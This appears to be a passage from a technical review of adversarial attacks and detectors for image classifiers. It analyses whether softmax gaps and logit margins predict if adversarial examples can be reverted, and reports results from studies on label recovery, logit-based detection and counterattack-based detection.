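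On ImageNet, the second-ranked class is a very good guess for the original class when an attack stops at the decision boundary. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, ran several attacks on four networks using 10,000 correctly classified images. DeepFool, which stops at the boundary, almost always swapped the top two classes and never pushed the original class below third place. PGD frequently pushed it out of the top 100.

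Two other studies measured the original class's average rank among the 1,000 ImageNet classes after iterative attacks. *FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) used five steps and a small limit on the change to each pixel. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) used 20 steps and a limit four times as large.

| Loss that the attack uses | ResNet-152, 5 steps, limit 4/255 | ResNet-50, 20 steps, limit 16/255 |
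|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 247 | 712 |
| C&W | 22 | 350 |
| Least likely class | 90 | 490 |

If the original class's average rank is in the hundreds, it can still rank second on many examples, but not on most. The attack's loss affects this rank because it determines which logits the attack changes. The C&W loss raises only the logit of the strongest wrong class and lowers that of the original class. Cross-entropy also raises the logits of other wrong classes, in proportion to their probabilities, so more of them can overtake the original.

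Zhang, Benz and colleagues designed a loss that lowers the true class equally against all the others. After 20 steps, the true class had an average rank of 1,000.00, so it came last on practically every image. Guessing the runner-up class then fails completely. A defender who knew which loss the attacker had used could still recover practically every label by choosing the class with the lowest logit, which the softmax gap does not measure.

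Adding random noise to the images raised the true class's average rank from 753 to 71 for cross-entropy and from 1,000 to 201 for the new loss. Noise can therefore restore much of the evidence for the true class without restoring the correct label.

An attacker can also choose which wrong class comes second, as attacks that raise two classes together do.

### Targets further down the ranking

Morimoto and colleagues used a second perturbation to recover labels, and their success depended heavily on which class the attacker targeted. Against untargeted attacks, their method recovered at least 91% of labels with each of seven attacks on each of three datasets. They then targeted the classes that the classifier had ranked second to fifth for the clean image. The table shows the percentage of labels recovered on ImageNet, with FGSM as the second perturbation.

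| Attack | Target ranked 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.7 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| BIM | 99.7 | 95.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 83.3 |

With FGSM, which moves in a straight line, reaching the fifth-ranked class required a change about ten times as long as the one needed to reach the second (a Euclidean length of 23.6 versus 2.4). With BIM, the length increased only from 0.23 to 0.33.

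The BIM examples are more informative about softmax gaps. At these settings, BIM stops close to the boundary, so the gaps were probably near zero whichever class it targeted, yet the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 10.9%. Morimoto and colleagues attribute such failures to a third class lying between the target and the original class, or to a second perturbation in the wrong direction. They found an example of each among FGSM examples on CIFAR-10.

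PRAC recovers more labels when the target is the least likely class than when it is chosen at random, because its lookup table relies on the attacker's choice being predictable. Recovering the label with a second perturbation depends instead on whether the target's region borders the original class.

### Using all the logits

Li, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, trained a small network to recover the label from all 1,000 ImageNet logits, without access to the image. The network had one hidden layer of 10,000 units and learned from clean and attacked examples. They trained a separate network for each attack on a ResNet-50, then tested each on 1,000 images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly before the attack. MIM is a version of BIM that adds momentum to its steps.

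| Corrector trained on | PGD images (%) | MIM images (%) | DeepFool images (%) | Carlini–Wagner images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| MIM | 70.3 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 19.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.4 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 66.8 |

A corrector trained on the attack that produced the examples recovers between two thirds and nine tenths of the original labels. PGD examples are among the hardest to revert with noise or a second attack, yet their original class can be identified from the logits three times out of four. So if an example is hard to revert, its original class isn't necessarily hard to identify.

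The transfer results show why a corrector has to be matched to the attack. For DeepFool examples, the most useful input was always the original class's logit, which stays high because DeepFool stops at the decision boundary. PGD doesn't leave that logit high, so the DeepFool corrector recovered none of the PGD examples. The PGD corrector relied instead on the logits of a few fixed classes, above all "manhole cover", regardless of the image. When Li, Xie and colleagues lowered those logits by 20, the correction nearly always failed.

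Part of this success may come from information that the attack adds. On another network, DenseNet-121, the corrector reached 88.29% accuracy on PGD examples, although the network had classified only 74.47% of the clean images correctly. PGD uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the attacked logits can contain information about the true label even when the network misclassified the clean image. Li, Xie and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", in which networks trained on attacked images learn to predict the label from the perturbation. An attacker who used only the network's own prediction would not leak the true label in this way.

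Other methods compare two sets of logits for the same input. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) adds random noise and measures how the logit difference between each pair of classes shifts. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (Xuan, Zhu and Li, 2023) first cleans the image with a network trained to remove adversarial changes, then chooses the class whose logit rises most.

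For example, suppose the wrong class has a logit of 9 and the original class a logit of 1, and cleaning changes them to 7 and 5. The label is still wrong, but the rule picks the original class because its logit rose by 4 while the wrong class's fell by 2. The rule is based on a pattern Xuan and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10, where 99.69% of successful attacks lowered the true class's logit more than any other logit.

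In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, cleaning alone gave 18% accuracy against 20-step PGD, and the new rule raised that to 70%. Against AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 55% to 78%. The rule gives wrong answers on clean images, so it needs a detector to run first. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the usual pattern of logit changes, though in their experiments such attacks took longer and succeeded less often.

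Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a label-recovery method against attackers who knew about it in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*. They trained a second network together with the classifier on clean and attacked images. For each image, this network produces a new table that gives the probability of every natural label for each label the classifier might predict, whereas PRAC uses one table for all images.

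On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 42.38% with ordinary adversarial training to 44.83% with the extra network, but under AutoAttack it rose only from 39.01% to 39.43%. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises the Euclidean length of the change, it rose from 0% to 43.17%. That attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so a thorough search should nearly always succeed. The large gain may therefore mean that the extra network made the search harder, not that it recovered the original labels.

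## Adversarial examples whose softmax output hides their strength

Ozbulak and colleagues argued in 2018 that the probability a classifier gives the wrong class is a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength, because examples with the same probability can have very different logits. People often use this measure, calling an example strong if the probability is high and weak if it is low, but an attacker can even make a strong example look weak.

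### Saturation at a probability of 1

Their first lemma concerns computers with limited precision. Suppose δ is the smallest positive number the computer can represent. Once the top probability exceeds 1 − δ, the computer stores it as 1, and raising the top logit further doesn't change the stored value.

This limit is easy to reach. If only two classes have sizeable probability, the top class's probability passes 0.9999 at a logit margin of 9.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, common in neural networks, that probability rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. With 999 rival classes that all had the same logit, reaching exactly 1 would take a margin of about 24.

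Ozbulak and colleagues made three adversarial versions of a photograph of an arctic fox, which a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with a probability of 0.99. The network labelled all three versions "radio" with a probability of 1, but their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about 23 for "radio". They call these adversarial examples *over-optimised*, because the attack continues after the wrong class has reached full confidence.

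The softmax gap is 1 for all three images, so it can't rank them by how easily they revert. The logit margin may still be recoverable from the full list of probabilities, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the top probability to the second. This works until the second probability rounds to zero, which happens at a margin of about 100 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 10 if a service rounds its probabilities to four decimals.

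Li and colleagues' experiment with minimum probabilities covered little of this range. Their strictest requirement, a probability of at least 0.9, guarantees a logit margin of only 2.2.

### Two classes raised together

According to the second lemma, the top probability falls if the top logit rises but another class's logit rises more. Take three classes, A, B and C, where C is the original class:

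| Logits of A, B and C | Probability of A | Softmax gap | Logit margin | Pairwise margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 5 | 10 |
| 40, 5, 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 35 | 40 |
| 4,000, 5, 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3,995 | 4,000 |
| 40, 39.6, 0 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 4,000, 3,999.6, 0 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.4 | 4,000 |

In the last two rows, the network looks unsure, but only about which wrong class to choose.

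The lemma holds only if the remaining classes have little probability, a condition its statement leaves out. For example, with logits of 2, 0 and 1.9, the top class has a probability of 0.49. Adding 1 to the first logit and 1.1 to the second raises that probability to 0.67, because the gap between the first and third logits grows. The attack that Ozbulak and colleagues built meets the condition, because two classes score far above all the others.

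Each step of that attack raises the logits of two chosen classes, giving more weight to whichever is lower. The leading class's probability therefore stays between 0.5 and 1 however long the attack runs. Starting from a photograph of an apple, the attack produced a series of images whose top logits rose while the softmax confidence fell. With three chosen classes instead of two, the confidence could fall to just above a third.

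Ozbulak and colleagues call these examples *multi-class optimised* and trace the idea to the Carlini–Wagner attack. But raising that attack's confidence parameter widens the softmax gap.

### Strength measured as transfer

Ozbulak and colleagues measured an adversarial example's strength by whether it transferred, meaning that an example made on one network also fooled another. They chose 2,500 ImageNet images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, and ran both attacks on each network for more than 500 steps. After each step, they recorded the top logit, its probability and whether the image transferred.

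For examples made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, the confidence of the over-optimised images jumped to 100% almost immediately. The confidence of the multi-class images stayed at about 60% while the share of images that transferred rose from 0% to 100%. The other pairs of networks behaved similarly.

The share reaches 100% only because Ozbulak and colleagues discarded the examples that had not transferred by the end. For each pair of networks, they removed 200 to 500 of the 2,500 examples, so between 80% and 92% of the full set had transferred.

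The experiment shows convincingly that confidence does not track an attack's progress, but it is weaker evidence that logits predict transfer. Each point in the plots averages all images at one step, and longer attacks usually change the image more as well as raising the logits. The plots therefore don't show whether, among images at the same step, those with larger logits transfer more often. Ozbulak and colleagues also warn that the top logit is not enough by itself, since its average drops quickly when an attack targets several classes.

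They did not limit the size of the perturbation, except by requiring the result to be a valid image. They expected that penalizing size would make the changes subtler without affecting the logits or probabilities, but they did not test this. Their expectation is unlikely to hold under a strict size limit, because a perturbation within that limit can change the network's logits only by a limited amount.

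### Larger margins under a fixed limit

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on transfer, did limit the perturbation. Its targeted attacks on 1,000 images could change each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness steps. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the target class's margin grew for a few iterations and then stalled.

This happens because the loss saturates. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and this is almost zero once the margin passes about 6. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the logits by 5 inside the attacker's loss, which lets the margin grow about five times as large before the gradient fades. In another version, they divided the logits by the current margin between the top two classes. The table gives the percentage of examples that a second network assigned to the attacker's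 target after 300 steps.

| Made on | Tested on | Usual loss | Logits divided by 5 | Logits divided by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 29.1 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The limit on how much each pixel could change was the same throughout, so a looser limit can't explain the gains. Larger margins probably helped, although dividing the logits also changes the direction in which the attack searches. Dividing by a larger number did not always help, since dividing by 100 gave 72.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, less than dividing by 5. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) notes that the best scaling differs between source networks, so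 an attacker has to choose it separately for each one.

Transfer is also a poor measure of resistance to reversal. It shows whether a second network makes the same mistake, not how easily the example can be returned to its original class on the first network. Weng and colleagues found that, with the usual loss, 77.4% of examples transferred when the target was the class ranked second for the clean image, compared with 7.0% when it was the class ranked last. In Morimoto and colleagues' experiments, examples with second-ranked targets were also the easiest to revert. The two studies used different attacks and networks, but the comparison suggests that the examples that transfer best may sometimes also be the easiest to revert.

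The same arithmetic limits what softmax gaps can predict about reversal, because a saturated gap can't rank examples by any property and a small gap may separate two wrong classes. But neither Ozbulak and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues ran a counterattack, so their results don't show that examples with larger logits are harder to revert.

### Flagging unusually large logits

If over-optimised examples have logits that no genuine image reaches, a defender can look for those logits directly. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a separate threshold for each class:

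threshold = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the class's logit over correctly classified training images. The difference Q₃ − Q₁ is the interquartile range. If the percentiles are 12 and 18 and k is 3, the threshold is 36, and the defender flags any image that the network assigns to that class with a higher logit.

| Dataset and network | Genuine images flagged at k = 3 | Smallest k that flags none | Logit range covered |
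|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

The false alarm rates are very low, but they were measured on the same images used to set the values of k in the third column.

Ozbulak and colleagues describe the last column as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but their formula uses only one adversarial example per class. From 500 adversarial examples for each class, they took the one with the highest logit, calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lies above the threshold, and averaged the results over classes. If the threshold is 40 and the highest logit is 200, the coverage for that class is 80%, even if the other 499 examples all stay below 40. The paper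 does not give the share of individual examples that the method detects.

Coverage is higher for ImageNet largely because attacks can push the logits much further there. The highest logits on ImageNet were about 200 times the highest on MNIST.

The threshold misses any adversarial example with ordinary logits, including most that stop at the decision boundary. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the threshold can keep the logits below it, and they propose the method only as a first check that takes little compute. The wrong class can still have a softmax probability close to 1 when the logits are kept below the threshold. An ImageNet example with one logit at 30 and the rest at 0 would stay below a threshold of 40, yet the wrong class's probability would differ from 1 by only about one part in ten billion.

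### Large logits under small perturbations

Unusually large logits do not require unlimited changes to the image. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, limited each pixel's change to 8/255 and combined all the logits into one score:

score = log[ exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_M) ].

This score is never lower than the top logit, so it stays high when an attack raises two classes' logits together. For example, logits of 40, 39.6 and 0 give a score of 40.5. On CIFAR-10, a threshold on the score detected 98.4% of PGD examples with a false positive rate of 1.6%. It detected 85.5% of examples from APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. The score rose with the number of PGD steps, so longer attacks were easier to detect.

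Beadini and Masi then defeated their own detector by adding a term to the attack that keeps the score low. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the scores of attacked and clean images largely overlapped, and the attack still reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero after a few more steps.

Other attacks avoid the threshold without being designed to. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD pushed the score far above that of clean images, but targeted APGD and FAB pushed it below. For the Carlini–Wagner and Square attacks, the scores of attacked and clean images overlapped completely. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ImageNet and again found that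 attacks differ in how they shift the logits.

The loss functions explain the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. Cross-entropy is the score minus the logit of a given class. Untargeted PGD maximises this loss for the true class, which raises the score. A targeted attack with the same loss minimises it for the target class, which tends to lower the score. The over-optimised "radio" images also came from a targeted attack, but that attack raised the target's logit directly and had no term to limit the score.

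A very high score might identify examples that are hard to revert, since PGD examples on ordinary networks withstand random noise, but none of these studies tried to revert the images they flagged.

### When saturation stops the search

Softmax saturation can make an image look harder to push into another class than it is. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with the logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then tested them without the division. The table shows their accuracy under two attacks with perturbations limited to 8/255.

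| Training temperature | 20-step PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

The last network seems almost immune to PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logits, fools it on most images. Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that these networks do not resist targeted attacks, and suggest that high temperatures leave no single wrong class for PGD to move towards.

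Saturation may be another cause. Dividing the logits by a temperature during training encourages the network to produce larger logits. When the division is removed after training, the correct class's probability could round to 1, leaving cross-entropy with no gradient for PGD to follow. The sudden jump between temperatures of 10 and 30 fits this explanation.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect better because it changes the temperature of already trained text classifiers, which leaves every decision unchanged. On a two-class set of film reviews, making the classifier extremely confident raised its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, from 17.8% to 54.4%. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the attacker adjusted the temperature before searching.

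Raina and colleagues also brought the classifier's average confidence down to 50.00007%, a softmax gap of about 0.0000014. A rule that adversarial examples with small gaps can be reverted would therefore have predicted that practically all of these examples could be.

Saturation can also stall a defender's counterattack. A large softmax gap may therefore correctly predict that the counterattack will fail, even if the original class is nearby.

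### What the logit margin cannot distinguish

The logit margin doesn't saturate. In the earlier table, it distinguishes the rows with top logits of 40 and 4,000, which have the same softmax gap. But an attacker can keep the margin as small as they want by raising the logits of two wrong classes together.

Using more of the logits does not necessarily help. Compare an attack that stops just past the boundary with the original class and one that raises two wrong classes, A and B:

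| | Stops at the boundary | Raises two wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 12 | 12 |
| Logit of B | 3 | 11.9 |
| Logit of the original class | 11.9 | 3 |
| Softmax gap | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logit margin | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pairwise margin | 0.1 | 9 |

Sorted from highest to lowest, the logits for both images are 12, 11.9 and 3. Any score that depends only on the sorted values is therefore the same for both, including the softmax gap, the top logit, the logit margin and the lead over the third class. Yet a small counterattack would probably restore the original class for the first image and change the prediction to B for the second.

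Lower-ranked logits can be useful for other tasks, such as recognising images unlike the training data. For this task, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the top logit with several others in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, and reduced the false positive rate by 6.73% compared with the top logit alone. Their method can't separate the two images here, because the images' sorted logits match at every rank.

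To tell them apart, a defender has to consider which classes the logits belong to, or how the logits change when the image does. A near-tie between a dog and a radio is more suspicious than one between two breeds of dog, which could plausibly result from an attack that stopped at the boundary. But an attacker who knows this can choose two similar wrong classes.

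## Trials of detectors that use output margins

Output margins might help a defender detect adversarial examples even where they don't predict whether those examples can be reverted. Some detectors use the model's output on the input as received, while others perturb the input and measure how the output changes. Detectors that perturb the input have done much better, and their scores depend less on the softmax gap itself.

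### The output as it stands

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, scored each image by how far its softmax output was from uniform, the output that makes all M classes equally likely:

score = ln M + p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_M ln p_M.

With ten classes, the score runs from 0 for a uniform output to 2.30 when one class has all the probability. An even split between two classes scores 1.61, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores 2.25.

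They observed that an attack is often easy to spot if it stops when the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%, because the top class usually has a higher probability than that on clean images. They did not publish detection rates for this test, but they measured how much harder an attack becomes when it must pass the test. On CIFAR-10, they required the attack to end with a score close to the average for clean images.

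| Allowed distance from the clean average | Euclidean size of the change | Largest change to any pixel | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

To pass the test, attacks made changes 2.5 to 6.6 times as large in Euclidean distance. But the largest change to any pixel less than doubled, and most attacks still succeeded. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that attackers can already bypass the softmax test.

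Many attacks produce high-confidence images without an extra constraint. Kalita and Singh's PGD images had higher confidence than clean ones about 98% of the time, so a detector that flagged low confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.02 on them, far worse than guessing. Flagging high confidence instead would work on those images but miss every attack that stops at the decision boundary. An upper limit on the logits, as in Ozbulak and colleagues' method, would miss the same attacks.

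### The change in output under noise

The detector in *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to many copies of the input and measures how much, on average, the logit of each other class k rises relative to the logit of the predicted class y. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector subtracts the average rise for clean images of class y and divides by the standard deviation.

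Suppose noise raises "cat" relative to "dog" by 0.3 logits on average for clean pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it raises "cat" by 2.3 logits on a new picture labelled "dog", the score is 10, because the increase is 10 standard deviations above the average. The detector flags the picture if the score for any class exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that about 1% of clean images exceed it. The score doesn't depend on how far "dog" led before the noise was added, so the detector can flag an image with a softmax gap close to 1.

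| Dataset and network | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | PGD | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | Carlini–Wagner | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks | PGD | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |

Closeness to the decision boundary doesn't explain these results. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest boundary, measured with DeepFool, was 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for clean ones. The attacked images were slightly farther away, so a detector that treated a short distance as a sign of attack would do badly on them.

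Noise moves the logits of attacked images in a distinctive direction. Moderate noise raised the original class's probability faster than that of any other rival class, but on average the original class never reached the top, so the noise did not revert the images. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that PGD examples on an ordinary network withstand noise. A detector can therefore find traces of the original class in images that the same noise fails to revert.

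### The response to a counterattack

A counterattack searches for the nearest boundary instead of sampling random directions. Worzyk and Kramer suggested using the counterattack's length as a detection score because it was usually shorter for adversarial digits than for clean ones. With FGSM as the counterattack, the same was true for examples from all five attacks they tried on CIFAR-10 and three of the four they tried on ImageNet.

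They compared only average lengths, using 99% confidence intervals, and gave no detection rates. With about 1,000 images in each group, each interval extends only 0.08 standard deviations on either side of the average, so two groups' intervals can be separate when their averages differ by just 0.17 standard deviations. If the lengths were normally distributed, that difference would give an AUROC of about 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

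Rottmann and colleagues did measure AUROC, for the Carlini–Wagner attack with its confidence parameter at zero. When they used the same version of the attack both times, the results were:

| What both attacks minimise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 0.919 | 0.987 |
| Euclidean length | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.963 | 0.956 |

Mixing different versions gave values between 0.892 and 0.997. These results support the theorem, but they don't cover attacks that continue past the boundary.

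The "undercover attack" in *Detection by Attack* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) perturbs each input and, as Rottmann and colleagues explain, measures the change in the softmax probabilities instead of the distance moved. Zhou and colleagues first train the classifier with adversarial examples among its training data, then train a small network to classify each input as adversarial or not. The average detection accuracy was 95.66%, but this figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

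How much a counterattack changes the softmax output depends partly on the gap beforehand. Suppose only two classes matter and the counterattack lowers the logit margin by 1. The softmax gap falls from 0.46 to 0 if the margin was 1, but by less than 0.0002 if it was 10. A large change can therefore mean that the output is sensitive to perturbation or that the margin was already small.

### Counting the steps

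In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe A²D, a method that counts the steps an iterative attack needs to change an input's class. An input that needs unusually few steps is probably adversarial.

On one CIFAR-10 network, with BIM as the counterattack, the AUROC was 0.712 for FGSM examples, 0.864 for BIM, 0.955 for JSMA and 0.998 for Carlini–Wagner. The method works best on the attack that stops closest to the boundary. The network also matters. This one classified only 80.3% of clean test images correctly, and many clean images were also easy to push into another class. On a network with 96.2% accuracy, the AUROC for FGSM examples was 0.998, although the attack settings were also different.

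Zhao and colleagues built a complete detector from four counterattacks, flagging an input if at least two of them moved it unusually easily. On ImageNet, the detector caught 96.4% to 100% of examples from each of four attacks, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. On CIFAR-10, it caught over 98% of JSMA and DeepFool examples but only 78.9% of Carlini–Wagner and 70.8% of FGSM examples, with a false positive rate of 9.8%.

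They also raised the Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence parameter κ and counted the steps again, using 100 images from each dataset. The softmax gap in the table is approximated from κ by assuming that only two classes matter. The distance to another class is estimated with CLEVER, which samples the slopes around an image.

| κ | Implied softmax gap | Steps, MNIST | Steps, CIFAR-10 | Estimated distance, CIFAR-10 |
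|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | about 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 31.3 | 24.5 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 42.6 | 34.4 | 0.13 |

This trial comes closest of the detector trials to showing that a larger margin makes an adversarial example harder to move, because only κ changes between the rows. The number of steps rises almost in proportion to κ. It doubles between κ = 4 and κ = 8, while the implied softmax gap rises by only about 0.04, so the logit margin would be a much better guide to the number of steps needed. The estimated distance grows more slowly than the number of steps, which suggests that some of the extra steps are due to a harder search rather than a more distant boundary.

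These are averages for each setting, so they don't show whether the margin ranks images within one setting. Zhao and colleagues also didn't report which class each image moved to, and a move to a third class would count the same as a return to the original.

### Two detectors built on the margin lemma

Zhang and colleagues base two detectors on their lemma, which gives an upper bound on the margin an attack of a given size can reach. Both detectors perturb the input to estimate the clean image's margin and the network's Lipschitz constant, and they work on existing classifiers without retraining.

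The simpler one, which the paper labels D_Adv, works as follows for a declared attack radius ε:

1. Record the predicted class and its logit margin m.
2. Run a counterattack of up to ten steps that stays within ε of the input and stops if the label changes. Record the lead m′ that the predicted class still has at the end point. If it has fallen behind, m′ is negative.
3. Estimate the local Lipschitz constant as L′ = (m − m′) / (√2 · d), where d is the distance the counterattack moved or ε, whichever is larger.
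4. Flag the input if m + m′ ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

Step 4 is the lemma with m′ in place of the clean margin and L′ in place of L. But the counterattack never moves farther than ε, so d always equals ε, and the right-hand side is m − m′. The test becomes m + m′ ≤ m − m′, which holds exactly when m′ ≤ 0. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out, and the detector flags an input if the counterattack removes the predicted class's lead.

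Two inputs with the same margin can therefore get opposite results. With ε = 0.5:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin m | 6 | 6 |
| Lead after the counterattack, m′ | −1 | 1 |
| Estimate L′ | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| m + m′ | 5 | 7 |
| √2 · L′ · ε | 7 | 5 |
| Result | Flagged | Accepted |

The other detector, D_lc, adds a search in the opposite direction. Starting from the input, it takes ten steps that increase the predicted class's margin, and ends at a point that the paper calls the *local centroid*. If M is the margin there and D is the distance between the centroid and the counterattack's end point (or ε, if that is larger), the new estimate is L′ = (M − m′) / (√2 · D). The detector flags the input if

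distance to the centroid ≥ (M + m′) / (√2 · L′) − ε.

The idea is that inputs near a decision boundary tend to be farther from their centroids. Substituting L′ into this formula shows that D_lc also flags every input whose label the counterattack changes. It can also flag inputs that keep their label, if the counterattack leaves them with only a small lead. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its false positive rates were at most about one percentage point higher than D_Adv's.

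In practice, both detectors closely resemble A²D but use a fixed distance instead of a count of steps. A perfect search would catch every attack within radius ε without a Lipschitz constant, because the clean image lies within that radius and is classified differently. It would also flag every clean image that an attacker could push into another class within ε, so the false positive rate depends mainly on how vulnerable the classifier is.

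### What "certified" covers

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection. Full certification requires a network with a known Lipschitz constant, such as SortNet, whose design keeps the constant at 1. The lemma's cut-off, a margin of √2 · L · ε, then catches every successful attack within the radius. The price on CIFAR-10 was a false positive rate of 10.5% at a radius of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% at 0.5, but those are the rates for the detectors with local estimates.)

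The paper compares this rule with a simpler one that rejects inputs whose certified radius is below ε. The simpler rule had a false positive rate of 86% at ε = 0.5 on the same network. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, so the two rules are identical if they use the same constants. Their results probably differ because the two calculations set those constants differently.

On ordinary networks, the certificate covers only the adversarial examples for which the local estimate L′ is large enough. For D_Adv and an attack that uses the whole radius, this means the counterattack must push the wrong class at least as far behind as the runner-up was on the clean image.

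Only someone with the clean image can check this. The remaining level is empirical protection, meaning the detector rejected an example in the experiments but gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also does not cover attacks beyond the declared radius, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them. This exclusion matters because the radii are small. An attack that changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit in other studies, has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. A radius that large is impractical on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where both detectors already reject over 99% of clean images at a radius of 1.

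### Catching attacks and rejecting clean images

The table gives the results for D_lc. The last column shows the share of successful attacks that D_lc both rejected and certified. ViT-B/16 is a transformer and the other networks are convolutional. The attack was PGD on the adversarially trained network and BIM on the others.

| Dataset and network | Radius | True positive rate | False positive rate | Certified |
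|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100.0% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100.0% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100.0% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | Not reported |

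A detector with a true positive rate of 100% can be useful or useless, depending on how many clean images it rejects. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are attacks within the radius, the detectors on ViT-B/16 at 0.1 and on the ordinary VGG16 at 0.5 both catch all 10, but the ViT-B/16 detector rejects about 360 clean images and the VGG16 detector rejects about 9,350.

The best result also concerns a very weak attack, limited to changes of length 0.1. A change of that length, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, BIM changed only 4.7% of ImageNet predictions within that limit.

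Adversarial training cut the false positive rate on VGG16 from 93.6% to 32.2% without any change to the detector. The training moves decision boundaries away from clean images, so the counterattack changes fewer of their labels.

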